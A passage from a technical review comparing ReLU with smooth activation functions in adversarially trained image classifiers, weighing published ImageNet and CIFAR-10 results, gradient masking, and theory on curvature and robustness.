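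They also doubled training to 200 epochs. The training loss fell to 2.62, almost as low as when the optimizer used the softplus slope. Ordinary accuracy rose by 2.6 points, but robust accuracy fell by 1.8 points. A lower training loss alone therefore doesn't explain why the smoother updates helped.

Xie and colleagues conclude from these two trials that more computation does not easily fix ReLU's weakness. The result for longer training may depend on their recipe, whose only regularization was weight decay, a mild penalty on large weights. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) extended training from 50 to 300 epochs for ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network that uses GELU, and robust accuracy rose by 2.1 points. They used two-step attacks and heavy data augmentation, which mixes, distorts or partly erases the training images. Longer adversarial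 training can therefore help under other conditions, but this comparison does not show whether the augmentation, the attack or the activation function made the difference.

Smooth activation functions also worked in much larger networks. With EfficientNet-L1, Xie and colleagues reached 58.6% robust accuracy and 82.2% ordinary accuracy, compared with 47.0% and 72.7% for the previous best defence. The two results come from different networks, so the 11.6-point lead in robust accuracy does not measure the effect of smoothness.

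### Tests with AutoAttack

PGD-200 takes 200 steps but still follows gradients, so gradient masking could inflate the robustness it measures. AutoAttack is the better check, but the AutoAttack comparison by Singh and colleagues does not include the ImageNet models that Xie and colleagues released.

The closest substitute is a comparison in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) by Bai, Mei and colleagues, including Xie. They trained ResNet-50 with ReLU and with GELU under nearly the same recipe, using one-step attacks, a perturbation limit of 4 and 100 epochs, then tested both networks with attacks of increasing strength.

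| Attack | ReLU (%) | GELU (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-5 | 38.70 | 44.01 | 5.31 |
| PGD-10 | 34.19 | 40.98 | 6.79 |
| PGD-50 | 32.47 | 40.28 | 7.81 |
| PGD-100 | 32.26 | 40.27 | 8.01 |
| AutoAttack | 26.41 | 35.51 | 9.10 |

AutoAttack lowers both figures by several points, so the PGD results overstate these networks' robustness. But GELU's advantage grows as the attack gets stronger, whereas gradient masking in the GELU network would make it shrink. Weak attacks overstate the ReLU network's robustness in particular. A five-step attack works relatively poorly against it, perhaps for the same reason that a one-step attack trains it less well.

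Bai and colleagues used this result to correct a comparison between vision transformers and convolutional networks. Earlier work had found the transformers more robust, but transformers normally use GELU and ResNets use ReLU. When the ResNet-50 also used GELU, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.51%, against 35.50% for a transformer of similar size.

When both types of network had only ordinary training, AutoAttack at the same perturbation limit reduced their accuracy to 0.0%, even though the transformer already used GELU. The large gains on ImageNet therefore occur when smooth activations are combined with adversarial training.

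The advantage appears smaller in comparisons with ReLU networks from other groups. Singh and colleagues measured 35.54% under AutoAttack for the GELU ResNet-50 and 33.18% for a ReLU ResNet-50 that another group had trained with three-step attacks. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *RobArch*, list 35.51% and 34.96% for a similar pair. These differences are 2.4 and 0.6 points, compared with 9.1 in the controlled test. The pairs differ in more than the activation function, and the GELU networks were also more accurate on unaltered images. Still, a ReLU network can evidently do much better than 26.41%, and part of the 9.1-point difference may arise because this one-step recipe suits ReLU poorly.

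### Smaller gains under other recipes

*Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also found that smooth activations improved robustness in a controlled comparison on ImageNet. It too used one-step attacks in training, but with a fast procedure that needs only 15 epochs. ResNet-50's accuracy against PGD-10 was 30.59% with ReLU, 33.12% with GELU and 34.07% with SiLU. Xie and colleagues found the same order, but SiLU's gain over ReLU was 9.3 points in their experiments and 3.5 in these.

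Peng and colleagues also tried PReLU, a LeakyReLU that learns its slope for negative inputs. It reached 30.38%, no better than ReLU. A slope for negative inputs was not enough to make adversarial training more effective, although it had prevented training from failing under analog noise. The comparison is imperfect because the network could have learned a slope close to zero, which would make PReLU nearly identical to ReLU. Even so, the PReLU and SmoothReLU results together make this slope an unlikely explanation for the ImageNet gains.

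Xie and colleagues give one figure for each setting and no spread, so they apparently trained each network once. Peng and colleagues trained the main versions of their improved network three times each, which gives an idea of how much results vary by chance. Their last change, from ReLU to SiLU, raised robust accuracy from 36.43% to 39.65%, with standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.27 points. If results in the earlier experiments varied by a similar amount, chance cannot explain gains of 4 to 9 points, but it could explain differences of half a point, such as the gain from a second attack step or the small decline with CELU.

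Smoothing more of the network did not always help. The improved network contains squeeze-and-excitation blocks, small side branches that learn how much to weight each channel of a layer's output. In the *RobArch* experiments, Peng and colleagues first replaced ReLU with SiLU in the main path, which raised robust accuracy by 2.9 points. When they replaced it in the side branches too, robust accuracy fell by 1.2 points, from 39.48% to 38.24%. This drop is evidence against the idea that every corner in the activation function simply makes the gradients worse.

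The gain shrinks further in a controlled test with stronger training attacks. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, started from a ResNet-50 that already classified ImageNet well and replaced its ReLUs with GELU or SiLU. Accuracy fell to zero because the weights had adapted to ReLU. They therefore retrained both modified networks briefly, along with an unchanged ReLU version. They then trained all three for 50 epochs with three-step attacks and tested them with AutoAttack.

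| Function | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 31.60 | 59.46 |
| GELU | 32.64 | 59.34 |
| SiLU | 33.40 | 60.58 |

SiLU is again ahead, but by only 1.8 points. One possible reason is that three steps let the attacker correct the errors that ReLU causes in a single step. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) likewise describes the original finding as being about weak training attacks. It reports a less clear trend on CIFAR-10, where Xie and colleagues also found exceptions.

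The number of steps probably does not explain the whole reduction. In the original experiments, a second step gave the ReLU network only 0.6 points. Smooth networks also benefit from extra steps. Singh and colleagues gained 1.1 points from a second step with a modified ConvNeXt-T, and 0.7 points from a third in a longer run. The fast procedure in *Robust Principles* used only one step, yet its gain from SiLU was much smaller than nine points.

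Other parts of the recipe differed too. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started from weights trained with ReLU, which may have favoured ReLU. To isolate the effect of the activation function, they fixed the batch normalization means and variances, which a standard recipe updates during training. They also used much heavier data augmentation. Training ReLU and SiLU networks from scratch under one recipe, with one, two, three and ten attack steps, would show how much of the gain depends on the attack.

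One-step training can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a network resists the one-step attack but loses nearly all its resistance to longer ones. Peng and colleagues encountered this after merely shrinking the filters in the first layer of ResNet-50. The ReLU network of Xie and colleagues did not collapse this way, since it still had 33.0% robust accuracy under PGD-200. But a milder form of the problem would be consistent with the loss of robustness in their longer run, and a smooth function might reduce it by making the one-step attack a better approximation of a longer one.

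Changes unrelated to the activation function can matter at least as much. Singh and colleagues kept GELU throughout and raised the robust accuracy of ConvNeXt-T from 37.1% to 48.6% by starting from a well-trained ordinary network, adding heavy augmentation and training for longer.

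## Repeating the result on CIFAR-10 and with later training methods

When Xie and colleagues tested smooth activation functions on CIFAR-10, the gains were smaller than on ImageNet, and not every function helped. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, with one-step attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255, twice the limit they used on ImageNet. Under AutoAttack, the network was 2.3 points more robust with softplus than with ReLU, and 0.7 points more robust with GELU. But it was less robust with SiLU, the best function on ImageNet, than with ReLU, and also less robust with ELU.

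Training error was also higher with these two functions than with ReLU, by 4.1% for SiLU and 10.6% for ELU. Using a smooth slope for the weight updates had lowered the training loss on ImageNet, but a continuous derivative evidently does not make training easier in every setting. Xie and colleagues note that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is very sensitive to its settings, and they leave the search for better ones to future work.

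One-step training is a poor choice on CIFAR-10. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with 28 layers, using ReLU and varying the number of attack steps in training. Robust accuracy was 33.48% with one step, 47.75% with two and 50.80% with ten. The second step added 14 points, compared with only 0.6 points for the ReLU network on ImageNet. The other CIFAR-10 experiments below used at least seven steps, so they test whether smooth functions still help when the training attack is strong.

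### Robust overfitting

In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on the test images often peaks partway through and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this pattern in 2020 and called it robust overfitting. The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that did best on held-out images.

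*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, by Vasu Singla and colleagues, links robust overfitting to the curvature of the activation function. They trained ResNet-18 for 200 epochs with ten-step attacks and tested it with PGD-20. They used ReLU, GELU, SiLU, Mish and LiSHT. Mish, x · tanh(ln(1 + eˣ)), resembles SiLU, and LiSHT, x · tanh(x), resembles the absolute value of x.

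| Function | Largest curvature | Robust training accuracy, end (%) | Robust test accuracy, end (%) | Gap (points) | Robust test accuracy, early stopping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 2 | 92.27 | 47.21 | 45.06 | 50.31 |
| ReLU | undefined at zero | 82.46 | 49.25 | 33.21 | 51.06 |
| GELU | about 0.80 | 65.45 | 49.31 | 16.14 | 50.15 |
| Mish | about 0.64 | 57.00 | 49.18 | 7.82 | 49.62 |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 56.15 | 48.91 | 7.24 | 49.41 |

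Among the smooth functions, the gap between training and test accuracy shrinks as curvature falls, because training accuracy falls. Going from ReLU to SiLU lowers robust training accuracy by 26 points but barely changes robust test accuracy. With early stopping, ReLU is the most robust of the five activation functions.

Low curvature makes the choice of when to stop training less important. On CIFAR-100, the ReLU network's robust accuracy fell from 25.91% at its best to 18.81% at the end of training, while the SiLU network's fell only from 25.82% to 24.29%. SiLU therefore leads by 5.5 points at the end of training, even though the two networks' best results are nearly equal.

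### Low curvature without smoothness

The functions in that table differ in more than curvature. LiSHT, for example, has a slope near −1 for very negative inputs, where the others have a slope near 0. Singla and colleagues therefore also varied the sharpness α of a single function, x / (1 + e^(−αx)). This is SiLU when α = 1 and approaches ReLU as α grows. Its largest curvature is α/2.

They then repeated the experiment with LeakyReLU, defining its approximate curvature as |1 − k|, where k is the slope for negative inputs. For k below 1, this equals the jump in the derivative at zero.

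| Function | Curvature measure | Robust training accuracy (%) | Robust test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU, α = 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.00 | 45.24 |
| SiLU, α = 1 | 0.5 | 56.15 | 48.91 |
| SiLU, α = 2 | 1 | 69.65 | 49.60 |
| SiLU, α = 4 | 2 | 83.00 | 49.92 |
| SiLU, α = 10 | 5 | 89.20 | 50.63 |
| LeakyReLU, k = 0.5 | 0.5 (approximate) | 52.74 | 48.71 |
| LeakyReLU, k = 0.3 | 0.7 (approximate) | 63.06 | 49.62 |
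| LeakyReLU, k = 0.2 | 0.8 (approximate) | 69.64 | 49.34 |
| ReLU, k = 0 | 1 (approximate) | 82.46 | 49.47 |
| LeakyReLU, k = −0.2 | 1.2 (approximate) | 85.89 | 48.16 |

The gap widens with curvature in both families, so narrowing it does not require a continuous derivative. Some pairs of rows also allow a fairly direct test of smoothness. SiLU with α = 2 and LeakyReLU with k = 0.2 fit the training data equally well, and SiLU's test accuracy is only 0.26 points higher. SiLU with α = 4 and ReLU are also close on the training data, and SiLU is 0.45 points ahead in testing. Singla and colleagues' two tables give 49.25% and 49.47% for what is apparently the same ReLU setup, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

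The SiLU networks' robust test accuracy at the end of training rose by more than five points as α increased from 0.5 to 10, so lower curvature did not make them more robust either. One plausible reason is that both families become straight lines at the low-curvature end: LeakyReLU with k = 1 is x, and SiLU with α = 0 is x/2. A network with nearly straight activation functions has less capacity to fit complicated data, which would explain the falling training accuracy and the smaller gap.

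Singla and colleagues do offer a theoretical reason to expect more robustness from low curvature. Suppose an attacker must raise a score by c to change the label, and the score rises with slope g and curvature ν along the attack direction. The smallest sufficient perturbation is

δ = (g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

With c = g = 1, this is 1 when there is almost no curvature, 0.73 when ν = 1 and 0.5 when ν = 4. The curvature of a network with one hidden layer depends directly on the second derivative of its activation function. Singla and colleagues also measured greater curvature in trained ResNet-18 networks whose activation functions bend more sharply.

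However, the formula holds c and g fixed, and training with a different activation function changes both. It also handles ReLU poorly, because a ReLU network is made of flat pieces. Its second derivative is zero except where the pieces meet, so its curvature in the formula would be zero. Singla and colleagues present the argument as intuition, not as a proof that robustness always falls as curvature rises.

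### Which part of the curve matters

In *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) changed one part of the curve at a time. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten-step attacks, repeated each setting three times and tested with AutoAttack.

They varied the slope of LeakyReLU and the scale of ELU for negative inputs from −2 to 2. Robust accuracy ranged from about 44% to 48% and was highest for both functions at zero, where each becomes ReLU. A nonzero slope for negative inputs had prevented training from failing under simulated hardware noise, but it did not improve robust accuracy here.

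They varied how sharply SiLU and softplus bend near zero. Standard softplus reached about 44%, standard SiLU 47.5% and ReLU 48%. Sharper versions of both smooth functions exceeded 49%, but accuracy fell again when they were almost identical to ReLU. The best curve was therefore smooth but bent much more sharply than the standard functions. This agrees with the test accuracies that Singla and colleagues measured, even though the two papers seem to conflict because one recommends high curvature for robust accuracy and the other low curvature for a small gap.

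For positive inputs, Dai and colleagues let the slope increase with the input while keeping ReLU's corner:

f(x) = x + α(√(x² + 1) − 1) for x > 0, and 0 otherwise

The slope starts at 1 and approaches 1 + α. Positive values of α improved robustness slightly, although they also raise the function's Lipschitz constant. When the network learned α during training, α settled at about 4, so the function could amplify a change in its input up to fivefold. Robust accuracy stayed within about half a point of ReLU's. The weights can compensate for a steep activation function, so the function's Lipschitz constant is a poor guide to the whole network's robustness.

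In a second set of experiments, the networks learned the shape of the function along with their weights. Dai and colleagues also introduced PSSiLU, which has one parameter for the sharpness of the bend and another for negative inputs:

PSSiLU(x) = x · (1/(1 + e^(−αx)) − β) / (1 − β)

All units in a network share the same α and β, so PSSiLU adds only two parameters. Some of the networks also trained on six million images made by a generative model. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent.

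| Function | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, synthetic images | WRN-28-10 | WRN-28-10, synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 48.46 | 53.67 | 51.95 | 59.27 |
| Softplus | 44.64 | 49.41 | 44.41 | 49.14 |
| SiLU | 47.41 | 54.07 | 48.39 | 55.10 |
| Softplus, learned sharpness | 49.28 | 56.78 | 52.74 | 60.94 |
| SiLU, learned sharpness | 49.64 | 55.20 | 51.92 | 60.37 |
| PSSiLU | 49.27 | 58.21 | 51.47 | 61.96 |

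Standard softplus is smooth and has low curvature, yet it is 4 to 10 points less robust than ReLU. Softplus with a learned sharpness is more robust than ReLU in all four columns. In the runs without synthetic images, the learned sharpness was 27 for ResNet-18 and 40 for WRN-28-10, giving curvatures of about 7 and 10.

The learned functions were more useful with extra data. PSSiLU's advantage over ReLU on ResNet-18 grew from 0.8 to 4.5 points. On WRN-28-10, PSSiLU was 0.5 points worse than ReLU without extra data and 2.7 points better with it. The paper's text reports a gain of 2.28 points for WRN-28-10 without extra data, but the accuracies in its table show the 0.5-point loss.

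These results also conflict with a remark by Peng and colleagues, who write that parametric versions of SiLU are more robust than SiLU on WRN-28-10 but less robust on ResNet-18. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, both parametric versions beat SiLU on both networks.

### Weight decay, network size and extra data

In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that ordinary training settings can matter more than the activation function. They compared the code behind many published defences and found three common values of weight decay. They trained WRN-34-10, a slightly deeper wide network, with each value and changed nothing else. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.43% with a weight decay of 0.0001, 48.72% with 0.0002 and 52.19% with 0.0005. Replacing ReLU with softplus at the highest value added only half a percentage point.

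In ResNet-18, softplus raised accuracy against PGD-10 from 53.58% to 54.30%, while GELU lowered it to 52.21%. Pang and colleagues suggest that smoothness helps small networks more than large ones. Their results for larger networks give little reason to expect any benefit from softplus. Pang and colleagues also trained the larger networks with TRADES, which penalizes differences between a network's predictions for an original image and its perturbed version. In four such comparisons, softplus changed accuracy under AutoAttack by between −0.44 and +0.08 points.

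Pang and colleagues also noticed that the functions with negative outputs did worse than ReLU in ResNet-18, and suggested that CIFAR-10 models do better with functions that never go below zero. Four of the functions with negative outputs (ELU, CELU, SELU and tanh) performed so badly at the usual weight decay that Pang and colleagues reduced it tenfold for them, so their results reflect both the activation function and the lower weight decay. GELU and LeakyReLU kept the usual value and are better evidence for the suggestion, although LeakyReLU was only 0.33 points behind ReLU.

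Gowal and colleagues' experiments with activation functions contradict the idea that negative outputs are harmful. SiLU, which can output negative values, was the most robust of the six functions they tested in WRN-28-10. They ran each comparison twice, once with CIFAR-10 alone and once with 500,000 additional images from a larger collection, labelled by another classifier.

| Function | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 only (%) | Robust accuracy, additional images (%) |
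|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50.80 | 58.41 |
| LeakyReLU | 51.00 | 58.55 |
| SiLU | 51.40 | 59.54 |
| GELU | 50.66 | 59.37 |
| Softplus | 50.61 | 57.83 |
| ELU | 49.20 | 56.48 |

The additional images moved GELU from slightly below ReLU to almost a point above it. Gowal and colleagues report a spread of about a quarter of a point for ReLU, so GELU's small deficit without the images could be chance, but its lead with them is probably real. Gowal and colleagues conclude that ReLU remains a good choice and that smooth functions other than SiLU do not reliably improve robustness.

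The effect of weight decay also depends on the rest of the training setup. Gowal and colleagues varied weight decay for ReLU too, and robust accuracy was nearly the same with 0.0001 (50.72%) as with 0.0005 (50.80%). Pang and colleagues had found that robust accuracy differed by almost six points between the same two settings.

### Does curvature explain the results better than smoothness?

The next table shows how robust accuracy differs from that of ReLU, in points. The attacks differ between studies, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. The figures from Singla and colleagues are for training with early stopping.

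| Study | Network | Attack steps in training | Softplus | SiLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 1 | +2.3 | lower | +0.7 |
| Pang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 10 | +0.7 | not tested | −1.4 |
| Singla and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 10 | not tested | −1.7 | −0.9 |
| Dai and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 10 | −3.8 | −1.1 | not tested |
| Dai and colleagues, synthetic images | ResNet-18 | 10 | −4.3 | +0.4 | not tested |
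| Dai and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 10 | −7.5 | −3.6 | not tested |
| Dai and colleagues, synthetic images | WRN-28-10 | 10 | −10.1 | −4.2 | not tested |
| Gowal and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 10 | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Gowal and colleagues, additional images | WRN-28-10 | 10 | −0.6 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

A continuous derivative is not enough to beat ReLU, since all three functions have one and more than half of the entries are negative. Curvature does not consistently predict robustness either. It increases from standard softplus to SiLU to GELU, but robustness does not rise or fall steadily from left to right in the first row or in Gowal and colleagues' results without additional images.

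Part of the disagreement over softplus may come from differences in its sharpness. Pang and colleagues took their settings from the ImageNet experiments, which included a softplus with α = 10. That version has a curvature of 2.5, ten times that of standard softplus. Dai and colleagues found that sharper versions did much better.

The results for SiLU are harder to reconcile. Gowal et al. and Dai et al. used the same type of network and number of attack steps, and no extra data, but SiLU gained 0.6 points in one study and lost 3.6 in the other.

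A possible reason is that the curvature a network experiences depends on its weights as well as its activation function. The sharpened SiLU satisfies

x / (1 + e^(−αx)) = SiLU(αx) / α

A network with standard SiLU can therefore match one with a sharper SiLU by multiplying each unit's inputs by α and dividing its outputs by α. The same rescaling has no effect on ReLU, because ReLU(αx)/α = ReLU(x). Weight decay, normalization and the initial weights affect the size of a unit's inputs, so they can make SiLU's bend effectively sharper or gentler without changing the shape of ReLU.

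This would fit the finding that several smooth functions needed a lower weight decay, which allows larger weights and so sharper bends. A standard SiLU network could already represent the same functions, so learning the sharpness may help by making a good solution easier to find. None of these studies tested the explanation. A direct test would be to train SiLU and ReLU networks at several values of weight decay and measure the size of each unit's inputs relative to the width of the bend.

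### Architecture and distribution shift

Training recipes can cancel the advantage of a smooth activation function on ImageNet as well. When Bai and colleagues trained their GELU transformer with the optimizer and light data augmentation normally used for ResNets, its accuracy against PGD-100 fell from 40.3% to 31.9%, slightly below the ReLU ResNet-50's.

After ordinary training, the transformer was clearly more accurate than ResNet-50 under distribution shift. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are difficult to recognize, it classified 12.2% of the images correctly, compared with 3.2% for ResNet-50. It was also more accurate on images with added blur, noise and similar corruptions, and on images whose textures had been replaced.

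Bai and colleagues tried to close this gap by changing the ResNet's learning-rate schedule, optimizer and data augmentation. The best combination raised its ImageNet-A accuracy only to 6.3%. They concluded that the transformer's advantage came mainly from self-attention, which relates different parts of an image to one another, but they did not try GELU in the ResNet for these tests. Their hybrid, which fed the features of a small ResNet into a transformer, beat ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A and the texture images, but its transformer part contained both self-attention and GELU. The experiments therefore provide no evidence on whether smooth activation functions help or hurt under distribution shift.

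Other architectural choices can also affect robustness. On ImageNet, Peng and colleagues tested every placement of activation functions within a block and found no benefit from using fewer of them. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) concludes that, on CIFAR-10, the layout of the blocks and the balance between depth and width are particularly important. For the same amount of computation, deep and narrow networks were more robust than shallow and wide ones.

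### Leaderboard results and a 2025 comparison

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under standard attacks, mainly AutoAttack. Successful entries have used smooth functions, but most entries change several things at once, so it is hard to tell from a high rank how much the function contributed.

In 2020, for example, Gowal and colleagues set a record of 65.88% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with additional training images, up from 59.53%. They used SiLU in their largest network, WRN-70-16. Their smaller WRN-28-10, the same size as the previous record holder, reached 62.80%, so about half of the improvement came from the larger network. The rest came from several changes to training, including SiLU, averaging the weights during training and using a larger share of additional images in each batch. In the separate test, SiLU had added 1.1 points. The additional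 images made a much larger difference, since the largest network reached only 57.20% without them.

In 2022, Dai and colleagues' WRN-28-10 with PSSiLU ranked first in its category on RobustBench, at 61.96%. In their experiments, adding the synthetic images raised the ReLU network's score by 7.3 points, and replacing ReLU with PSSiLU added another 2.7.

A more recent paper, *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025), does vary the activation function on its own. Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues trained a modified ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 11 functions, using seven-step attacks, images with random noise and slightly softened labels. They trained each version once with a fixed learning rate and once with a steadily falling one.

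| Function | Robust accuracy, fixed learning rate (%) | Robust accuracy, falling learning rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 67.96 | 50.67 |
| RReLU | 67.00 | 57.60 |
| Softplus | 49.72 | 58.86 |
| CELU | 42.02 | 57.64 |
| SiLU | 38.85 | 45.45 |
| GELU | 38.25 | 37.54 |

Softplus trailed ReLU by 18 points with a fixed learning rate but led it by 8 points with a falling rate. RReLU, a LeakyReLU whose negative slope varies randomly during training, also beat ReLU with the falling rate, by 7 points, even though it is not smooth. Dang and colleagues recommend ReLU for a fixed learning rate.

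Their test is too weak to settle the question. It used a one-step attack, which can make a network look far more robust than it is. They also added random noise to the test images, with a standard deviation about three times the attacker's limit, because such noise can disrupt a carefully chosen perturbation. The results also vary widely between runs. Elsewhere in the paper, apparently the same ReLU network with the falling learning rate reached 55.95% instead of 50.67%, a difference larger than some of the gains over ReLU.

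## Smooth activations without adversarial training, and in robustness proofs

Bai and colleagues' ImageNet comparison is evidence against the idea that smooth activations such as GELU and SiLU protect a network without adversarial training. AutoAttack reduced their ordinarily trained GELU transformer to 0.0% accuracy. Weaker attacks leave some accuracy, but they can make ReLU networks look more robust than they are.

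### Hidden gradients in ReLU networks

Xie and colleagues tested this on two ResNet-50 networks with ReLU, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. They attacked each network with PGD-1, computing the gradient first with ReLU's slope and then with the slope of softplus at a sharpness of 10. The networks kept ReLU and the same weights, so only the attacker's gradient changed.

| Training | Accuracy, attack with ReLU's slope (%) | Accuracy, attack with softplus's slope (%) |
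|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Adversarial | 48.7 | 48.0 |

The first network lost nearly a quarter of its apparent robustness when the attacker had a more useful gradient. The remaining 12.9% probably reflects the weakness of a one-step attack. For the adversarially trained network, the choice of slope mattered much less than the number of steps. PGD-200 lowered the ReLU baseline's accuracy to 33.0%.

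The corner in a ReLU can hide a weakness from an attacker who relies on gradients. Suppose a network's score is 1 − 20 · ReLU(x − 0.04), a positive score means the correct answer, and the attacker can move x by at most 0.1 from its starting value of 0. The ReLU is off at the start, so the gradient is exactly 0 and the attacker can't tell which way to move x, even though the score at x = 0.1 is −0.2 and the answer there is wrong. With the softplus slope, which is 0.40 at the starting point, the gradient is −8, so the attacker can tell that increasing x lowers the score.

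An image activates thousands of units, so the gradient of a real network is rarely zero. But the gradient still leaves out the units that are off, which is a mild form of gradient masking.

Xie and colleagues also checked whether gradient masking explained the robustness of their adversarially trained SiLU network. Its accuracy was 48.7% against 5 attack steps, 43.7% against 10, 42.7% against 50 and 42.3% against 200, so the attack had nearly stopped improving. When they doubled the perturbation limit from 4 to 8, accuracy fell by more than 25 percentage points, and at a limit of 16 the attack defeated the network completely. If the network had stayed accurate under such large perturbations, that would have suggested gradient masking.

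### A discontinuous activation function

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) made gradients less informative on purpose by replacing ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero. This function's output can jump when its input changes slightly, whereas ReLU has a jump only in its slope. For example, if k is 1 and a layer has the values 1.00 and 0.99, the output is (1.00, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the second value to 1.01, the output becomes (0, 1.01). With ReLU, the second output would have risen by only 0.02.

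Xiao and colleagues wanted these jumps in order to make adversarial examples hard to find, though they did not claim to eliminate them. They proved that in a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, even a small change in the input's direction very probably changes which units win. The gradient at one point then gives little information about nearby points. The jumps are much sparser when the weights change and the image stays fixed, which they give as the reason such networks can still learn.

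The k-winners-take-all networks were more robust than the ReLU networks in every test. The tests covered several architectures, with ordinary and adversarial training, and used PGD and other attacks that had full access to the network.

Stronger attacks overturned this result. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, including k-winners-take-all, and circumvented every one with attacks adapted to it. The earlier attacks had missed damaging perturbations that already existed.

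Researchers had broken earlier gradient-hiding defences by substituting a smooth approximation when they computed gradients, much as Xie and colleagues later did with ReLU. Xiao and colleagues anticipated this attack but argued that it would fail against k-winners-take-all because the approximation's errors would build up from layer to layer. But an attacker needs only a reliable way to find directions that increase the loss, which doesn't require an accurate gradient.

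A function with jumps in its output did better than ReLU under standard gradient-based attacks, so a ranking based only on those attacks would have put the less smooth function first.

### Robustness from a different activation function

One smooth activation function does seem to make small networks much harder to attack after ordinary training. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, studied networks with one hidden layer in which each unit raises the output of ReLU to a power p:

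max(0, w · x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹

Here w is the unit's weight vector and ‖w‖ is its length. With p = 1 this is ReLU. With p = 2 or more, the slope approaches zero from both sides of the point where ReLU has a corner, so the function is smooth. Min and Vidal call it a polynomial ReLU.

Their theory assumes artificial data. Each of two classes consists of several clusters, K in total, and the cluster centres are unit vectors at right angles to one another. Every input is one of these centres plus a little random noise. A network can classify such data almost perfectly by learning either one average direction for each class or the direction of every cluster.

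Only the second solution is robust when there are many clusters. Suppose there are ten clusters, six in the first class and four in the second, and the input lies at the centre of a first-class cluster. An attacker moves the input 0.1 away from each of the six first-class centres and 0.1 towards each of the four second-class centres. The length of this perturbation is √(10 · 0.1²), or about 0.32.

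In the averaging network, the evidence for the first class falls from 1 to 0.9 − 5 · 0.1 = 0.4. The evidence for the second class rises from 0 to 4 · 0.1 = 0.4, so the input now lies on the decision boundary. In the cluster network with p = 3, the score falls only from 1 to 0.9³ − 4 · 0.1³, or about 0.73.

In general, a perturbation slightly longer than 1/√K defeats the averaging network, so it becomes easier to attack as the number of clusters grows. For any K, the cluster network with p of at least 2 withstands perturbations up to a length of about 0.71, which is half the distance to the nearest centre in the other class.

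Min and Vidal proved these results for the two constructed classifiers. They conjectured that ordinary training from very small initial weights leads to the averaging solution with ReLU and to the cluster solution when p is at least 3. They proved part of this, about the directions units turn in early in training, for data exactly at the cluster centres. Their simulations with ten clusters agreed with the conjecture.

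A ReLU network can be robust despite its corner. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) describes a setting in which a robust ReLU network exists, but training converges to one that much smaller perturbations can defeat. For similar clustered data, Min and Vidal cite a proof that a ReLU network can be robust if its units align with the clusters and have carefully chosen thresholds, but training does not find that network.

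Min and Vidal also trained their networks to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, which do not satisfy the assumptions about the data. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and in the last two columns the attacker can change each pixel only by a limited amount.

| p | Derivative jump at zero | Unaltered images (%) | Changes up to 0.05 (%) | Changes up to 0.1 (%) |
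|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ReLU) | 1 | 98.1 | 51.2 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 98.2 | 84.4 | 34.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 98.2 | 89.2 | 52.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 98.0 | 91.3 | 63.7 |

The jump in the derivative disappears between p = 1 and p = 2, but robust accuracy keeps rising after that. At the larger limit, robust accuracy almost doubles between p = 2 and p = 4, although both functions are smooth. A continuous derivative therefore cannot explain the whole gain.

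Min and Vidal attribute the benefit to the power, which suppresses a unit's response to inputs that point away from its weights. With p = 3, a response of 0.9 becomes 0.73, while a response of 0.1 becomes 0.001. GELU reduces 0.1 only to about 0.054 and is almost the same as ReLU for large inputs, so these results give little reason to expect the same benefit from GELU.

The digit experiments used a version of PGD, an attack that relies on gradients. The slope of x³ or x⁴ is close to zero for small inputs, which could weaken the attack, so some of the measured robustness might come from gradient masking. Testing with an attack that uses no gradients would help to rule this out.

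### Proofs that rely on low curvature

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A robustness certificate is a proof that, for a particular input, no perturbation within a given radius can change the prediction. The prediction may still be wrong, so researchers report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the network's prediction is both correct and certified at a stated radius. The radii below limit the total (Euclidean) length of a perturbation, while the attack limits in the adversarial training experiments applied to each pixel separately.

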